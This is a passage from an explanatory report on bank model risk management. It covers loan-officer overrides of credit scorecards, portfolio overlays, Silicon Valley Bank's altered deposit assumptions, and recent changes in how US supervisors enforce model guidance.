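The same test can't work for the 180 applicants whom officers refused against the scorecard's advice, because the bank doesn't know how many of them would have defaulted. It lost no money on them, but that is true of every applicant it refuses. An officer who approves too many people will therefore eventually have defaults to explain, but one who refuses too many won't.

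FICO suggests that a bank with many high-side overrides approve a small portion of them anyway and track how the loans perform. But defaults among people with good scores are rare, so a small sample provides little evidence. Suppose the scorecard predicts a default rate of 3% for the 180 applicants and the officers believe it is 6%. Approving 18 of them would produce about 1 default if the officers are right and about 0.5 if the scorecard is right. Approving all 180 would produce about 11 defaults if the officers are right and about 5 if the scorecard is right, a gap of a little over two standard deviations. The bank would therefore have to approve every applicant its officers wanted to decline on the high side for a year to get evidence about as strong as it has for the low side.

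According to BankersOnline's *OCC Credit Scoring Study*, some high-volume lenders have done something similar for applicants whom the scorecard would refuse. They briefly approved everybody and gave the worst applicants very low credit limits. This limits losses, but people may treat a small credit line differently from the loan they asked for.

### What officers know that a model doesn't

Experiments avoid some of these problems by comparing lenders with more discretion and lenders with less. For *Machine + Man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2019) worked with a company that sells credit scores to firms whose customers pay after delivery. A neural network produced a score and a recommended credit line for each customer. The experiment covered 428 of these firms and close to 500,000 customers. From December 2018, a randomly chosen half of the firms could move a slider to raise or lower the recommended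 line, and the company told them to use the slider to reflect their own expertise and private information.

The gap between the credit these firms gave and the credit the model recommended grew by 18% more than in the control group. The firms made a few large increases and many small cuts, and did not lend more in total. Their customers' later payments and credit scores also improved more than those of the control group's customers.

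Firms with the slider took on better credit risks than firms without it only when little was public about the customers, which were private companies with no published accounts and no presence on social media. When competing with other lenders for a customer, firms with the slider took on worse risks but gained sales. The first result fits the case for informational overrides, and the second shows that staff may use discretion for purposes other than predicting default. The credit was short-term and interest-free, and the data end in February 2019, three months after the slider was introduced.

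*The Value of Man in AI + Man* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) analyses 18,490 loans that a Chinese online lender made to small businesses in 2024. The lender's machine-learning model recommended whether to lend, how much, at what rate and for how long. An officer then interviewed the applicant for about half an hour and made the final decision. The model had recommended refusing 60.9% of these loans.

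On average, the officers' decisions earned less than the model's terms would have, by about 0.5% of the loan amount. The median difference was almost zero, and the officers did better than the model on 52% of loans, but a few very bad results pulled the average down. Officers' results were about 0.9 percentage points better when their notes recorded information such as a family's willingness to help with payments. They were about one point worse with borrowers from the officer's home town and about 1.4 points worse with borrowers who also had loans elsewhere. Results were also worse in the last working hour on Fridays, when officers may have been hurrying to meet a weekly target.

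These figures don't show whether the overrides were a good idea. For a loan that the model would have refused, Chen and colleagues had to estimate what the lender would have earned by making it on the model's proposed terms, usually a smaller amount at a higher rate. Lending on those terms isn't the same as refusing the loan. They also had no data on applicants whom the officers turned down. And 60.9% is a share of approved loans, so it can't be compared with the OCC's low-side rate, which is a share of applicants below the cut-off.

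By the reasoning of the 2011 guidance, so many reversals would still be a reason to review the model. After Chinese regulators capped interest rates, the lender's automated system could no longer charge enough for risky loans and was refusing too many applicants, so the lender brought officers back in 2023. The officers were partly making up for a model that no longer suited the lender's business.

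### Incentives and altered inputs

Discretion works less well when officers earn more by approving more. Agarwal and Ben-David (2014), in *Do Loan Officers’ Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?*, studied a bank that moved officers from a fixed salary to pay based on volume. The officers made 31% more loans, the average loan was 15% larger, and the default rate rose by 28%. An override report from such a bank would reflect the pay scheme at least as much as the model.

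Banning overrides does not stop staff from influencing ratings. In *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020) examined almost 250,000 consumer loan applications at a lender that calculated ratings from hard information alone, such as recorded income. The loan officers' pay depended on volume. They could not override a rating on instinct, but they could re-enter an application with different figures.

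An earlier version of the paper by Berg and colleagues shows that officers made more attempts when an application was just short of the cut-off, and that when the lender moved the cut-off, the extra attempts moved with it. Applications with more attempts were also more likely to end in default, which suggests that the officers weren't merely correcting mistakes. A lender like this could have a recorded override rate of zero. To find the real rate, it has to keep every version of an application and compare the number of attempts on either side of the cut-off.

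### Adding a score to human judgment

Paravisini and Schoar (2015), in *The Incentive Effect of Scores*, ran an experiment in the opposite direction by giving credit scores to a small-business bank's credit committees, which had been deciding without them and relied heavily on soft information. The researchers introduced the scores at random. The scores made the committees more productive and lending more profitable, and committees referred fewer decisions to managers. Innovations for Poverty Action (2014) adds that the committees resolved more of the difficult cases, even though the score gave them no new information.

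Committee members also worked harder when they merely expected to receive a score later. Some of the benefit seems to have come from knowing they would have a score to compare with their own judgment. This is a reason to have officers record their opinion before they see a model's output, which would also make it easier to tell afterwards whether the officer or the model was right.

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) reports a randomised experiment on car loans in which algorithmic decisions earned 10.2% more profit than human ones and had a 6.8% lower default rate. People did about as well as the algorithm on simple, low-risk loans, but much worse on risky and complicated ones. That is discouraging for low-side overrides, which are by definition loans to people with poor scores. However, the experiment compared two separate processes and did not test officers who could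 see the algorithm's recommendation.

Tian Lu of Arizona State University tested that combination in another field experiment. Loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when Lu encouraged them to question an AI system than when they accepted its recommendations automatically, according to ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026). This supports effective challenge on individual loans, but it is evidence for questioning a model before deciding, not necessarily for reversing it often.

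### Overrides when conditions change

None of these studies was designed to test overrides during a distribution shift. Costello and colleagues had five months of data and warn that they can't assess long-run effects. Berg and colleagues studied a change in the lender's cut-off, not in its customers. The cap on Chinese interest rates did change conditions, but it came before the loans that Chen and colleagues studied, and they did not measure how well officers responded to it.

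A shift can also make the record of overrides misleading. Suppose the true default rate in band 1 doubles to 24%, and the officers still pick applicants half as risky as the rest of the band. Their 100 loans produce 12 defaults, as the scorecard predicted, so the bank wrongly concludes that the scorecard is accurate and the officers add nothing. If the default rate in the whole band had fallen to 6%, officers who chose at random would have looked skilled. Since the bank now makes no other loans in band 1, it has to look at loans from the same months just above the cut-off. If those borrowers are also defaulting at twice the forecast rate, the problem is the scorecard.

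The number of overrides might give an earlier warning than their results. Suppose a large employer near several branches announces that it will close, and officers start refusing its staff even though their scores are still good. About 750 people with scores above the cut-off apply to the invented bank each month, and officers normally refuse 15 of them. A total of 38 refusals this month would be six standard deviations above normal, and officers would have recorded the employer in the reason codes. The scorecard's default figures would take more than a year to show any effect. Officers can react just as quickly to a rumour, so a jump in overrides is a reason to investigate, not proof that the model has failed.

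### After SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve, OCC and FDIC left the passage on overrides out of SR 26-2. The new guidance does mention overlays, which adjust a model's output for a whole portfolio. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 bulletin, in which it had given formulas for override rates, requested reports of overrides by reason and objected to leaving grey zones uncounted.

Banks can still let staff override models and can track the results. Laws against discrimination still give lenders a strong reason to record who made each exception and why. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies say that outcomes analysis helps to evaluate expert judgment where a model's design relies on it substantially, but this covers judgment built into the model, not an officer's decision to reverse the model. A bank could read the general advice to monitor models and listen to users as covering overrides.

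The instruction to treat overrides as evidence about the model is gone. A bank that keeps only the records it needs for fair lending will know whether its officers treated similar applicants alike. But it may never compare defaults on the loans they approved as exceptions with the scorecard's forecasts, or notice that officers have started refusing applicants who still score as safe.

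## Overlays and changed assumptions: judgment applied to a whole portfolio

A bank that learns its scorecard is too optimistic about a whole group of borrowers can leave the model unchanged and add to its total loss reserves, an adjustment known as an overlay. Overriding decisions one at a time wouldn't correct the reserves. A bank can also change an assumption inside a model, such as how long depositors will leave their money in the bank, and run it again. In both cases, a few managers change a figure for the whole bank, so a mistake can cost far more than a bad override.

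Banks mostly need overlays when conditions move outside the range of a model's data. A model fitted to years of low interest rates can't show how borrowers will cope with high ones, and the bank has to set its reserves before it finds out.

### From a gap in the data to an adjusted reserve

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, sets out a fairly detailed procedure in *Model risk management principles for banks* for every adjustment to a model's output, including overlays and overrides.

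Suppose the invented bank has lent $10,000 to each of its 10,000 borrowers and loses $6,000 on each default. The scorecard predicts 395 defaults in the next twelve months, so the bank holds a reserve of $2.37 million. Interest rates then rise from 2% to 5%. The fixed mortgage rates of 2,000 borrowers end this year, but the scorecard does not include mortgage payments.

A bank can find a gap like this before anyone defaults if it has recorded the range of conditions in which it expects the model to work. *Thematic feedback on accounting for IFRS 9 expected credit losses (ECL)* (Bailey, 2025), a PRA letter to banks' finance chiefs, calls these limits operating boundaries. Better-run banks required them for every new model and regularly checked whether current and forecast conditions fell inside them. Other banks had no such process and did not plan to introduce one.

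Next, the bank estimates the size of the gap. The scorecard expects 80 of the 2,000 borrowers to default. Staff consider one scenario in which most borrowers cut their spending and defaults rise to 100, and another in which many also lose their jobs and defaults reach 160. The two scenarios, weighted equally, average 130 defaults, 50 more than the scorecard's forecast. The overlay is therefore $300,000, which takes the reserve to $2.67 million.

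The equal weights are a guess, so the bank has to write down why it needs the overlay, how it calculated the adjustment, and what would lead it to reduce or remove the overlay. For material models, the PRA expects approval at a suitable level, such as a risk or audit committee. Reports should show results with and without the adjustment. An independent reviewer should check the data and the reasoning, and ask whether the gap comes from a flaw the developer should fix.

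A year later, 118 of the 2,000 borrowers have defaulted. That is more than four standard deviations above the scorecard's forecast and about one standard deviation below the adjusted forecast, so the overlay helped. The bank can see this only because it kept both forecasts. Bailey wants British banks to monitor performance before and after adjustments.

The developer now has data on borrowers facing higher mortgage payments and can add the payments to the scorecard. Once the developer does so, the bank has to remove the overlay. If the new scorecard forecasts 118 defaults, leaving the overlay in place would raise the total to 168. The PRA also expects banks to set triggers so that prolonged use of an adjustment leads to validation and repair.

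### When caution replaces repair

In 2011 the Federal Reserve and OCC accepted that informed conservatism, including explicit additions to a model's output, can be an effective way to manage model risk. But they said it was "not an excuse to avoid improving models".

A bank that adds 10% to its modeled reserves every year can avoid finding out why the model's estimates are too low. If the gap grows to 20%, the addition no longer covers it, and nobody has started fixing the model. The agencies also warned that excessive conservatism can lead users to discount the model. A lending manager who knows that a forecast is padded will subtract some of the padding, and may subtract too much.

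An adjustment may also be less cautious than it looks. The agencies gave the example of picking an extreme point on a distribution that the model has estimated wrongly. Suppose a trading model puts daily volatility at 1% of a portfolio's value when it is really 3%. If results are normally distributed, moving from the 99th to the 99.9th percentile loss raises the estimate from 2.3% to 3.1%, still well below the true 99th percentile loss of 7%. The agencies therefore wanted banks to define and measure their conservatism, and noted that an initially conservative assumption may not stay that way.

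SR 26-2 lists overlays, adjustment and redevelopment as possible responses to a model that no longer performs as expected. The Federal Reserve and OCC, now joined by the FDIC, leave the choice to each bank's policy and do not repeat the warning about conservatism. In Britain, the PRA's *PS6/23* (2023), which explains changes to the draft principles, describes model adjustments as an important risk management tool. But the principles keep a similar safeguard, under which banks should still consider whether repeated adjustments for the same limitation are a sign of a flawed model.

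### Loss models in the pandemic

When the pandemic began, banks had only recently started to base their reserves on future losses predicted from economic forecasts. IFRS 9, the international standard that requires this, took effect in the European Union in 2018, according to the ESRB (2023), the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system. The largest American banks adopted a similar rule in 2020.

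Suppose the invented bank has a loss model fitted to years when unemployment was between 4% and 10%. At 4% unemployment, the model forecasts a default rate of 3.95%, and each extra percentage point lowers a borrower's log-odds of repaying by 0.15. If the bank enters the US unemployment rate for April 2020, 14.8%, the forecast rises to about 17.2%, or 1,720 defaults among 10,000 borrowers. The calculation assumes that people who lose their jobs also lose their income, but relief payments largely prevented that loss of income in 2020.

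The same support could make a model too optimistic a few months later. Payment suspensions had raised credit scores, and they also kept arrears low, so a model that relied on recent arrears would rate struggling borrowers as safe. A developer who refitted the model to 2020 data might conclude that unemployment hardly matters. Banks in the United States, Britain and the euro area adjusted their models' results by hand, and had good reasons to adjust in either direction.

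The feared wave of defaults did not happen. According to the ECB, euro-area banks stayed profitable and well capitalised through the pandemic and the energy crisis that followed. American banks, which had built up reserves rapidly in early 2020, released much of them in 2021.

The reserves may still have been reasonable when banks set them. If a bank sees a 70% chance of 400 defaults and a 30% chance of 1,700, it should reserve for 790, the average weighted by probability. If 400 people then default, the reserve is almost twice what the bank needed, even though the forecast may have been reasonable. Governments were also deciding how much support to give while banks were making their forecasts. One such episode provides little evidence about whether bankers' judgment improved on their models.

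### Overlays for risks without a history

Many banks kept their overlays after the pandemic and used them for other risks. The European Central Bank began a review of 51 large banks in November 2022 and repeated it using figures for the end of 2023, as it reports in *IFRS 9 overlays and model improvements for novel risks* (2024). The review covered risks from energy supply, supply chains, inflation, the environment, geopolitics and high interest rates, none of which had enough historical data for the banks' usual loss models.

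Overlays accounted for about a quarter of the reserves against performing loans (loans that borrowers were still repaying). That share had not visibly declined since the pandemic. It varied widely between banks, and the ECB attributed part of the variation to unsupported methods and subjective estimates. About a third of the banks had no sound process for handling the information behind their overlays.

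The ECB still preferred a well-reasoned overlay to a statistical model fitted to too little data. It thought that forcing new risks into such a model would degrade it, but that ignoring those risks would be even worse. This differs in emphasis from the American guidance of 2011, in which the normal remedy was to repair the model. The ECB expected some of these gaps to last for the foreseeable future, because more data on old crises will not help a bank predict the effects of a new kind of crisis.

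Between 12% and 21% of the banks, depending on the risk, relied mainly on older models that adjust default rates for national economic forecasts. The ECB objected that a trade war might bankrupt exporters without reducing national output. For example, a bank might lend to 1,000 exporters and 1,000 firms that sell at home, all with a 3% chance of default. If the log-odds of repaying fall by 1 for the exporters and rise by 1 for the other firms, the average log-odds are unchanged. But expected defaults rise from 60 to 89, because the exporters' default rate rises to 7.8% while the other firms' rate falls only to 1.1%.

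The most serious faults were in how banks applied their overlays. Under IFRS 9, a bank reserves for twelve months of expected losses on an ordinary performing loan. If the risk of default has risen significantly since the bank made the loan, it moves the loan to "stage 2" and reserves for expected losses over its remaining life.

Suppose the 2,000 borrowers with expiring mortgage rates have three years left on their loans, and the bank expects 130 of them to default each year. Ignoring discounting, it needs a reserve of $780,000 to cover the first year's losses, or $2.34 million to cover all three years if all the loans move to stage 2. A bank that adds $300,000 to its total reserve but leaves the loans in stage 1 has accounted for the risk when setting the reserve but not when assigning the loans to a stage.

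The ECB called this a contradiction. Only 49% of the banks said that their adjustments affected the staging of loans even partly, up from 43% in the first review. Banks whose adjustments did not affect staging had lower reserves relative to their loans. They might have had safer borrowers, but the accounting would also lower their reserves. The ECB observed that banks have a natural incentive not to improve their methods, because finding out more about possible losses tends to raise reserves.

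The review did change how banks treated climate and environmental risks. The share of banks reserving for them rose from 16% to 55% in a year, though a third still ignored them. This is evidence that supervisors can get banks to make an adjustment, but it is harder to establish whether the adjustment is the right size.

British supervisors worried mainly that banks had not made all the adjustments they needed. The PRA raised this concern in 2023, when inflation and interest rates were squeezing borrowers, and again in 2024. In September 2025, Bailey reported that adjustments for affordability and refinancing had generally fallen, in some cases because the shock to incomes had already reached many of the borrowers. Banks were partway through multi-year plans to replace weak models and had made more progress in consumer lending than in corporate lending. Zanders, a consultancy, found that most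 Dutch banks also reduced their overlays in 2024.

Losses had remained low in the meantime. The audit firm Forvis Mazars' *Financial reporting of European banks* (2025) describes measures of credit risk in banks' 2024 accounts as historically low. If a bank cut an overlay in those conditions, the size of the cut wouldn't show whether it did so because the danger had passed, because a better model now covered it, or because managers wanted the profit.

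### Reserves and profits

An overlay can also make a bank's profits look steadier than they are. Suppose a bank earns $10 million before loan losses in a good year and adds $2 million to its reserves through an overlay. The next year it earns $6 million and releases the $2 million. If nothing else changes, it reports an $8 million profit in both years. A supervisor might welcome larger reserves in good times, but releasing them the next year hides the fall in earnings from investors.

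The ECB looked for signs of this by comparing the 51 banks' reserves with their profits before loan losses at the end of 2023, both as a share of performing loans. It found a statistically significant relationship between higher profits and larger overlays, but no such relationship between profits and the reserves calculated by the banks' models. The ECB took this as a sign that banks used overlays to manage earnings, though not as an argument against overlays in general.

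Comparing different banks on one date can't show that any of them smoothed its profits over time. The more profitable banks may have charged higher rates to borrowers who were more exposed to the new risks, and their models may not have captured that exposure. The contrast with the modelled reserves is still suspicious, because both sets of reserves were supposed to cover expected losses on the same loans.

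The comparison also does not show whether overlays improved forecasts. To find out, the ECB would need each bank's forecasts with and without its overlay, and several years of actual losses on the same loans. The monitoring the PRA has asked for could eventually provide these data for British banks.

### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank adjusted an assumption about its deposits in 2022, less than a year before it failed. It served technology start-ups and their investors, and it tripled in size between 2019 and 2021 as venture capital flowed into its customers' accounts. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured at the end of 2022, according to *Evolution of Silicon Valley Bank*, part of the Federal Reserve's April 2023 review of the failure. The bank had invested much of its depositors' money in long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise.

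One of its main measures of this risk was the economic value of equity, the present value of its assets minus the present value of its liabilities. The bank estimated how far this value would fall if interest rates rose by, for example, one percentage point. The estimate depends heavily on deposits, which make up roughly 80% of American banks' liabilities, according to Liberty Street Economics (2023), a New York Fed blog. If customers leave their money in accounts that pay little while market rates rise, the deposits become a cheaper source of funds, which offsets some of the loss on the bonds.

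In a simplified example, a bank has $100 billion of assets, $90 billion of deposits and $10 billion of equity. Duration measures how much a value falls when rates rise, so assets with a duration of four years lose about 4%, or $4 billion, if rates rise by one point. The bank's policy is that equity should not fall by more than 20%.

| Assumed duration of deposits | Fall in value of deposits | Fall in economic value of equity | Within the 20% limit? |
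|---|---|---|---|
| Two years | $1.8 billion | $2.2 billion (22%) | No |
| Three years | $2.7 billion | $1.3 billion (13%) | Yes |
| One year | $0.9 billion | $3.1 billion (31%) | No |

Changing the assumed deposit duration from two years to three removes the breach, though the bank still holds the same bonds. If customers move their money sooner than expected and the true duration is one year, the risk is more than twice what the bank reports.

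Silicon Valley Bank did much the same in April 2022, according to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, another part of the review. Its measure of economic value had exceeded internal limits most of the time since September 2020. Management lengthened the assumed duration of deposits, based on a consultant's study and in-house analysis, and the measured risk fell. The review does not name the person or committee that approved the change.

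The assumption that deposits would last longer was plausible in itself, since many depositors accept low interest for years. But Silicon Valley Bank had received much of its money recently, had little history to study, and served an unusual group of customers who could all need cash at once. Interest rates were also rising quickly, which tends to shorten the duration of deposits. The Federal Reserve's reviewers called the change poorly supported.

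Few people at the bank were in a position to stop the change. The financial risk group worked with the business more as a collaborator than as a challenger. The bank did not back-test its interest-rate models and did little sensitivity testing. Internal auditors had reported wrong data and poor governance in these models since December 2020, but lacked the standing to get the problems fixed. The chief risk officer left in the same month as the change, and the bank did not fill the post until December. The board's risk committee received reports of the breaches, but the reviewers found no evidence that the full board knew about them.

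Silicon Valley Bank discussed the proposed change with supervisors in January 2022, before making it. They recorded no concerns, although the change did not match the bank's experience. Supervisors had noticed weaknesses in the bank's management of interest-rate risk in each year's examination from 2020 but had not issued a formal finding. The Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) lists an examination of the bank's model risk management that began in July 2022 and also produced no findings.

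Between March and July the bank made its position worse by removing its hedges against rising rates. Customers began to draw down their deposits and move money into accounts that paid interest, so the duration of deposits fell, contrary to the model's assumption that it had lengthened. The measure of economic value soon breached its limits again. In November supervisors issued a finding that the bank's interest-rate simulations were unreliable, because a model had predicted rising interest income while income was falling. They planned to downgrade the bank's rating for interest-rate risk, but the bank failed before they did.

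Management used a similar remedy for its liquidity stress test, which estimates whether a bank could meet withdrawals in a crisis. At the end of August 2022, the test showed a 30-day shortfall of about $18 billion. In October, the bank changed its assumptions about undrawn loans and payments during the day, which reduced its estimated liquidity needs by about $13 billion. The Federal Reserve said management's intent was unclear, but changing assumptions was not an appropriate way to get back within limits.

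Deposits fell from over $200 billion in March 2022 to about $166 billion just before the run. By the end of 2022, the bonds the bank intended to hold to maturity were worth $15.2 billion less than their value in its accounts, nearly as much as its $15.5 billion of equity. According to Bloomberg Law, the annual report that the bank published two weeks before the failure left out the economic-value measure, which the bank had previously disclosed.

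On 8 March 2023 the bank announced a loss on the sale of other bonds and a plan to raise capital. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day and asked for another $100 billion the day after, together 86% of the bank's deposits. California's banking regulator closed the bank on 10 March. The Federal Reserve OIG reports an estimated cost to the deposit insurance fund of $16.1 billion.

The changed assumption made inaction easier to defend at a time when the bank could still have sold bonds or kept its hedges. It did not cause the run, and the run might have happened without it. The bank had tolerated breaches of its limit for years before it changed the model, so a few more months of reported breaches might have made no difference.

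### Adjustments that correct and adjustments that silence

The invented bank's overlay and Silicon Valley Bank's assumption both rested on judgment about customers for whom there was little data. The overlay raised the reported risk and the assumption lowered it, but direction alone is a poor guide to whether the judgment is sound. Some banks in the ECB's review may have used cautious-looking overlays to smooth their profits. A change that lowers measured risk can also be right if the old model was too strict.

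When a bank changes a model soon after breaching a limit, and the change removes the breach, a reviewer should ask whether anyone would have proposed the change without the breach. The same question applies to JPMorgan's new VaR model of 2012. The explanation may be innocent, because a breach also prompts people to look for errors. But the evidence for the change then has to be strong enough to persuade someone who doesn't benefit from it.

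A bank can make such a change easier to challenge by reporting the results under both assumptions. If a risk committee sees a fall of 22% under the old assumption and 13% under the new one, it knows that compliance depends entirely on how long customers stay. Reporting only the 13% would hide both the breach under the old assumption and the disagreement over which assumption to use.

The bank should also say in advance what would prove the adjustment wrong. The invented bank's overlay implied 130 defaults, a number it could check within a year. Silicon Valley Bank could have checked its assumption much sooner, because it knew its customers' balances every day. In April 2022 it could have agreed to restore the old assumption if deposits fell by more than a stated amount or moved too quickly into interest-paying accounts. Deposits were already falling in the second quarter, about nine months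 before the run.

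## How supervisors enforce the rules and what their inspections found

A bank supervisor's examiners might be able to stop a bad model, or a convenient change to a good one, when nobody inside the bank can. They can ask for almost any file, and their pay doesn't depend on the bank's profits. But they look at each model only briefly and keep most of their findings secret.

### From a request to an order

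Examiners usually begin a review of a bank's models with a letter requesting its policies, model inventory, recent validation reports and a list of unresolved problems. They then choose a few models and follow each one through the files. They mostly review the bank's own checks and seldom rebuild a model. For example, if a validator objected to something two years ago, they want to know what happened next.

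Suppose the invented bank were a thousand times larger, with 10 million borrowers, $100 billion of loans and $12 billion of capital. OCC examiners discover that nobody has compared the scorecard's forecasts with actual defaults since its launch two years ago. If they consider this serious enough, they issue a "matter requiring attention" (MRA), a formal written finding that the board and management must act on. The OCC first made its manual on these findings, *Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), public in August 2026. Under the manual, each finding covers a single concern and has five elements.

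| Element | What the examiner might write |
|---|---|
| Concern | Nobody has compared forecast with actual defaults for two years |
| Cause | The bank gave nobody this task when it launched the scorecard |
| Consequence | If default rates in the two worst bands have doubled, yearly losses will exceed the forecast by $1.44 billion |
| Corrective action | Compare forecasts with outcomes in every band and correct the reserves |
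| Commitment | Head of consumer credit to finish by 31 March |

Examiners have to state what the bank must achieve, without prescribing in detail how. They may not write "we recommend" or "management should", because those phrases would make the action sound optional. Managers who have no plan ready during the examination get 30 days from receiving the letter to provide one. Examiners then normally record progress every quarter. If the bank misses the deadline, or its fix doesn't work, the finding becomes past due and the OCC may escalate it to an enforcement action.

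Supervisors can order a bank to stop a practice, fine it or, in the extreme case, terminate its deposit insurance. In January 2013 the OCC issued an order against JPMorgan that covered its model risk management, and that September it fined the bank $300 million for the London Whale affair.

Most of the pressure comes earlier, through ratings. Examiners grade a bank's management, and the bank's status as "well managed" depends partly on that grade. This status affects which financial activities a banking group can undertake and how quickly regulators process its applications, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *OCC and FDIC Redefine “Unsafe or Unsound Practices”* (2026). A bank that hopes to buy a competitor therefore has a reason to fix its scorecard monitoring. The American Action Forum, a think tank, describes MRAs as informal communications that often work as mandates.

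### The legal force of the 2011 guidance

SR 11-7 was guidance rather than a regulation, and examiners could not fine a bank simply for departing from it. But the Federal Reserve intended it for both banks and the supervisors assessing them, and applied it to every bank it supervised, with allowance for size and complexity. An examiner who thought a bank's validation was weak could compare it with the guidance and write a finding about the weakness.

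In 2021 the agencies adopted rules under which examiners may not criticise a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, though they may use guidance to illustrate sound practice. The distinction makes little difference to a bank that has received a finding. Davis Polk, another law firm, says examiners long treated the 2011 text as if it had the force of law. That text called only for a yearly review of models, and in 2025 the OCC clarified to community banks that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

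The OCC's old test for a matter requiring attention (MRA) was fairly easy to meet. A practice qualified if it departed from sound governance, controls or risk management and could hurt the bank's condition. Going two years without comparing forecasts with defaults would almost certainly have qualified. The OCC's enforcement manual, *Bank Enforcement Actions and Related Matters* (2023), still covered "deficient practices" in general, including unsafe or unsound ones. The 2026 version replaces that broad category with violations, unsafe or unsound practices and noncompliance with certain safety standards.

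### What examiners have to show now

In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism", but in a footnote they keep the power to act on unsafe practices and violations of law. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), a notice to the banks it supervises, says that non-compliance "alone" will not bring criticism. The FDIC's wording probably better describes how the statement and the footnote work together.

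The 2021 rules already barred criticism for non-compliance, so the larger change came in August 2026, when the OCC and FDIC redefined what examiners can criticise. Under the new rule, which took effect on 2 November, an enforcement action for an unsafe or unsound practice requires imprudent conduct that has caused material financial harm, is likely to cause it, or is likely to put the deposit insurance fund at material risk. According to the OCC's bulletin on the rule, *Unsafe or Unsound Practices and Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), merely possible harm isn't enough.

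The test for an MRA is easier to meet, because examiners only have to show that such harm "could reasonably be expected" under current or reasonably foreseeable conditions. A violation of banking law can also support an MRA, but the OCC plans to issue one on that basis only if the violation is substantive. Examiners report lesser violations separately and can require the bank to correct them. A weakness that breaks no law and doesn't meet the MRA test becomes a "supervisory observation". The bank doesn't have to respond to an observation, and examiners aren't allowed to track its response or turn the observation into an MRA just because the bank ignored it. They can still consider the underlying weakness when they rate the bank.

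The Federal Reserve did not join the rule but set similar thresholds in internal instructions. In April, Guynn and Williams (2026), in *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles*, told staff that a finding about safety and soundness requires "a significant probability of significant harm" to the bank's finances, unless significant harm has already occurred. Enforcement against an unsafe practice requires an "abnormal" probability of abnormal harm, where abnormal means substantially more than significant. The Federal Reserve's *Updated Statement of Supervisory Operating Principles* (2026) followed on 24 September. The agency can revise such instructions again without the public consultation that a regulation requires.

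For the enlarged bank, the extra $1.44 billion of losses would equal 12% of its capital, which an examiner could reasonably call material. If defaults have risen by only a tenth, and only in band 2, the extra losses are $72 million, or 0.6% of capital, and the examiner may have grounds only for an observation. Nobody knows which of these has happened, because the bank has not compared its forecasts with its defaults.

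The OCC lets examiners consider a range of outcomes, as long as they don't rely on speculation. Examiners could point to rising unemployment, or get the loan records and do the comparison themselves. The Federal Reserve's staff likewise need enough evidence to make their estimate of harm plausible. A loss that leaves the bank less than "well capitalised" would clearly count as significant harm. If the enlarged bank has $100 billion of risk-weighted assets, losing $1.44 billion takes its total capital ratio from 12% to about 10.6%, still above the 10% it needs for that status. Guynn and Williams don't treat this as the only test, but it suggests how large a loss they have in mind.

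The August rule also sets a lower threshold of harm for findings at large or complex banks than at community banks, and lets the OCC look at a single business line instead of the whole balance sheet.

Findings can now close sooner as well. Once the enlarged bank has made its comparison and examiners are satisfied that the correction works, the OCC requires them to close the MRA without waiting to see whether the improvement lasts. Examiners must rely substantially on the work of the bank's internal auditors if those auditors have a satisfactory rating and have checked the fix. If the same problem comes back within three years of closure, the examiner can issue a repeat finding. Early closure is awkward for a lending model because a bank can produce one good report in a quarter, but it takes more than a year to learn whether staff will keep producing it and act on the results.

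Failing to address an MRA is not by itself an unsafe or unsound practice, according to Orrick's *OCC and FDIC finalize uniform standards for matters requiring attention* (2026). To escalate a neglected MRA as an unsafe or unsound practice, the agency must also meet the stricter test of likely or actual harm. However, if a bank leaves a violation of the Bank Secrecy Act, an anti-money-laundering law, uncorrected after examiners have reported it, the law may require the OCC to issue an order. Supervisors could therefore still act against failures like TD Bank's without showing that the failures endangered the bank, but they would find it harder to pursue a lender for not checking its default forecasts.

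### The case for lighter rules

The Bank Policy Institute (BPI), which lobbies for large American banks, wanted SR 11-7 repealed. It argued in a letter to the White House's science and technology office that outdated frameworks were delaying AI tools for fraud detection, cybersecurity and risk management, according to FindKnowDo's *Bank Policy Institute Says AI Oversight Requires "Calibrated Regulatory Approach"*. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, said in May 2026 that supervisory guidance should not be a barrier to new tools, according to remarks published by the Federal Reserve.

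Delay has a cost that banks and supervisors may both overlook. If a new fraud model would save a bank $1 million a month and validation takes six months, the bank loses $6 million in savings. The old model may also get worse in the meantime. No examiner would write a finding about the lost savings, but a new model that fails may lead to several findings.

Jonathan Gould, who heads the OCC, warns in PYMNTS's *OCC and FDIC Set New Test for Unsafe Bank Practices* that "check-the-box compliance" can distract examiners and executives from risks that could cause a bank to fail. Supporters of the August rule told the OCC and FDIC that a high share of findings concerned non-financial risks, and that bank staff were spending more and more time on examiners' demands. JPMorgan's faulty VaR spreadsheet, which passed a formal review, is a fair example of what worries them.

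The new approach might also make banks more candid. If a bank finds a serious deficiency itself and promptly starts a reasonable fix, the Federal Reserve will normally treat it as an observation instead of an MRA. That gives managers a reason to want their validators to find problems before examiners do.

### The case against

According to *BPI says SR 11-7 should go; bank model risk chiefs say ‘no’*, a Risk.net report, senior model risk executives at American banks disagreed with the BPI and wanted consistent supervision and audit of models. They wanted to keep SR 11-7 even though they were among the people it burdened most. They had an interest in keeping it because it helped to justify their departments, but it also gave them influence. A validator could tell an impatient head of trading that the supervisor expected a proper review, and this argument is weaker if the supervisor has promised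 not to criticise the bank for skipping it.

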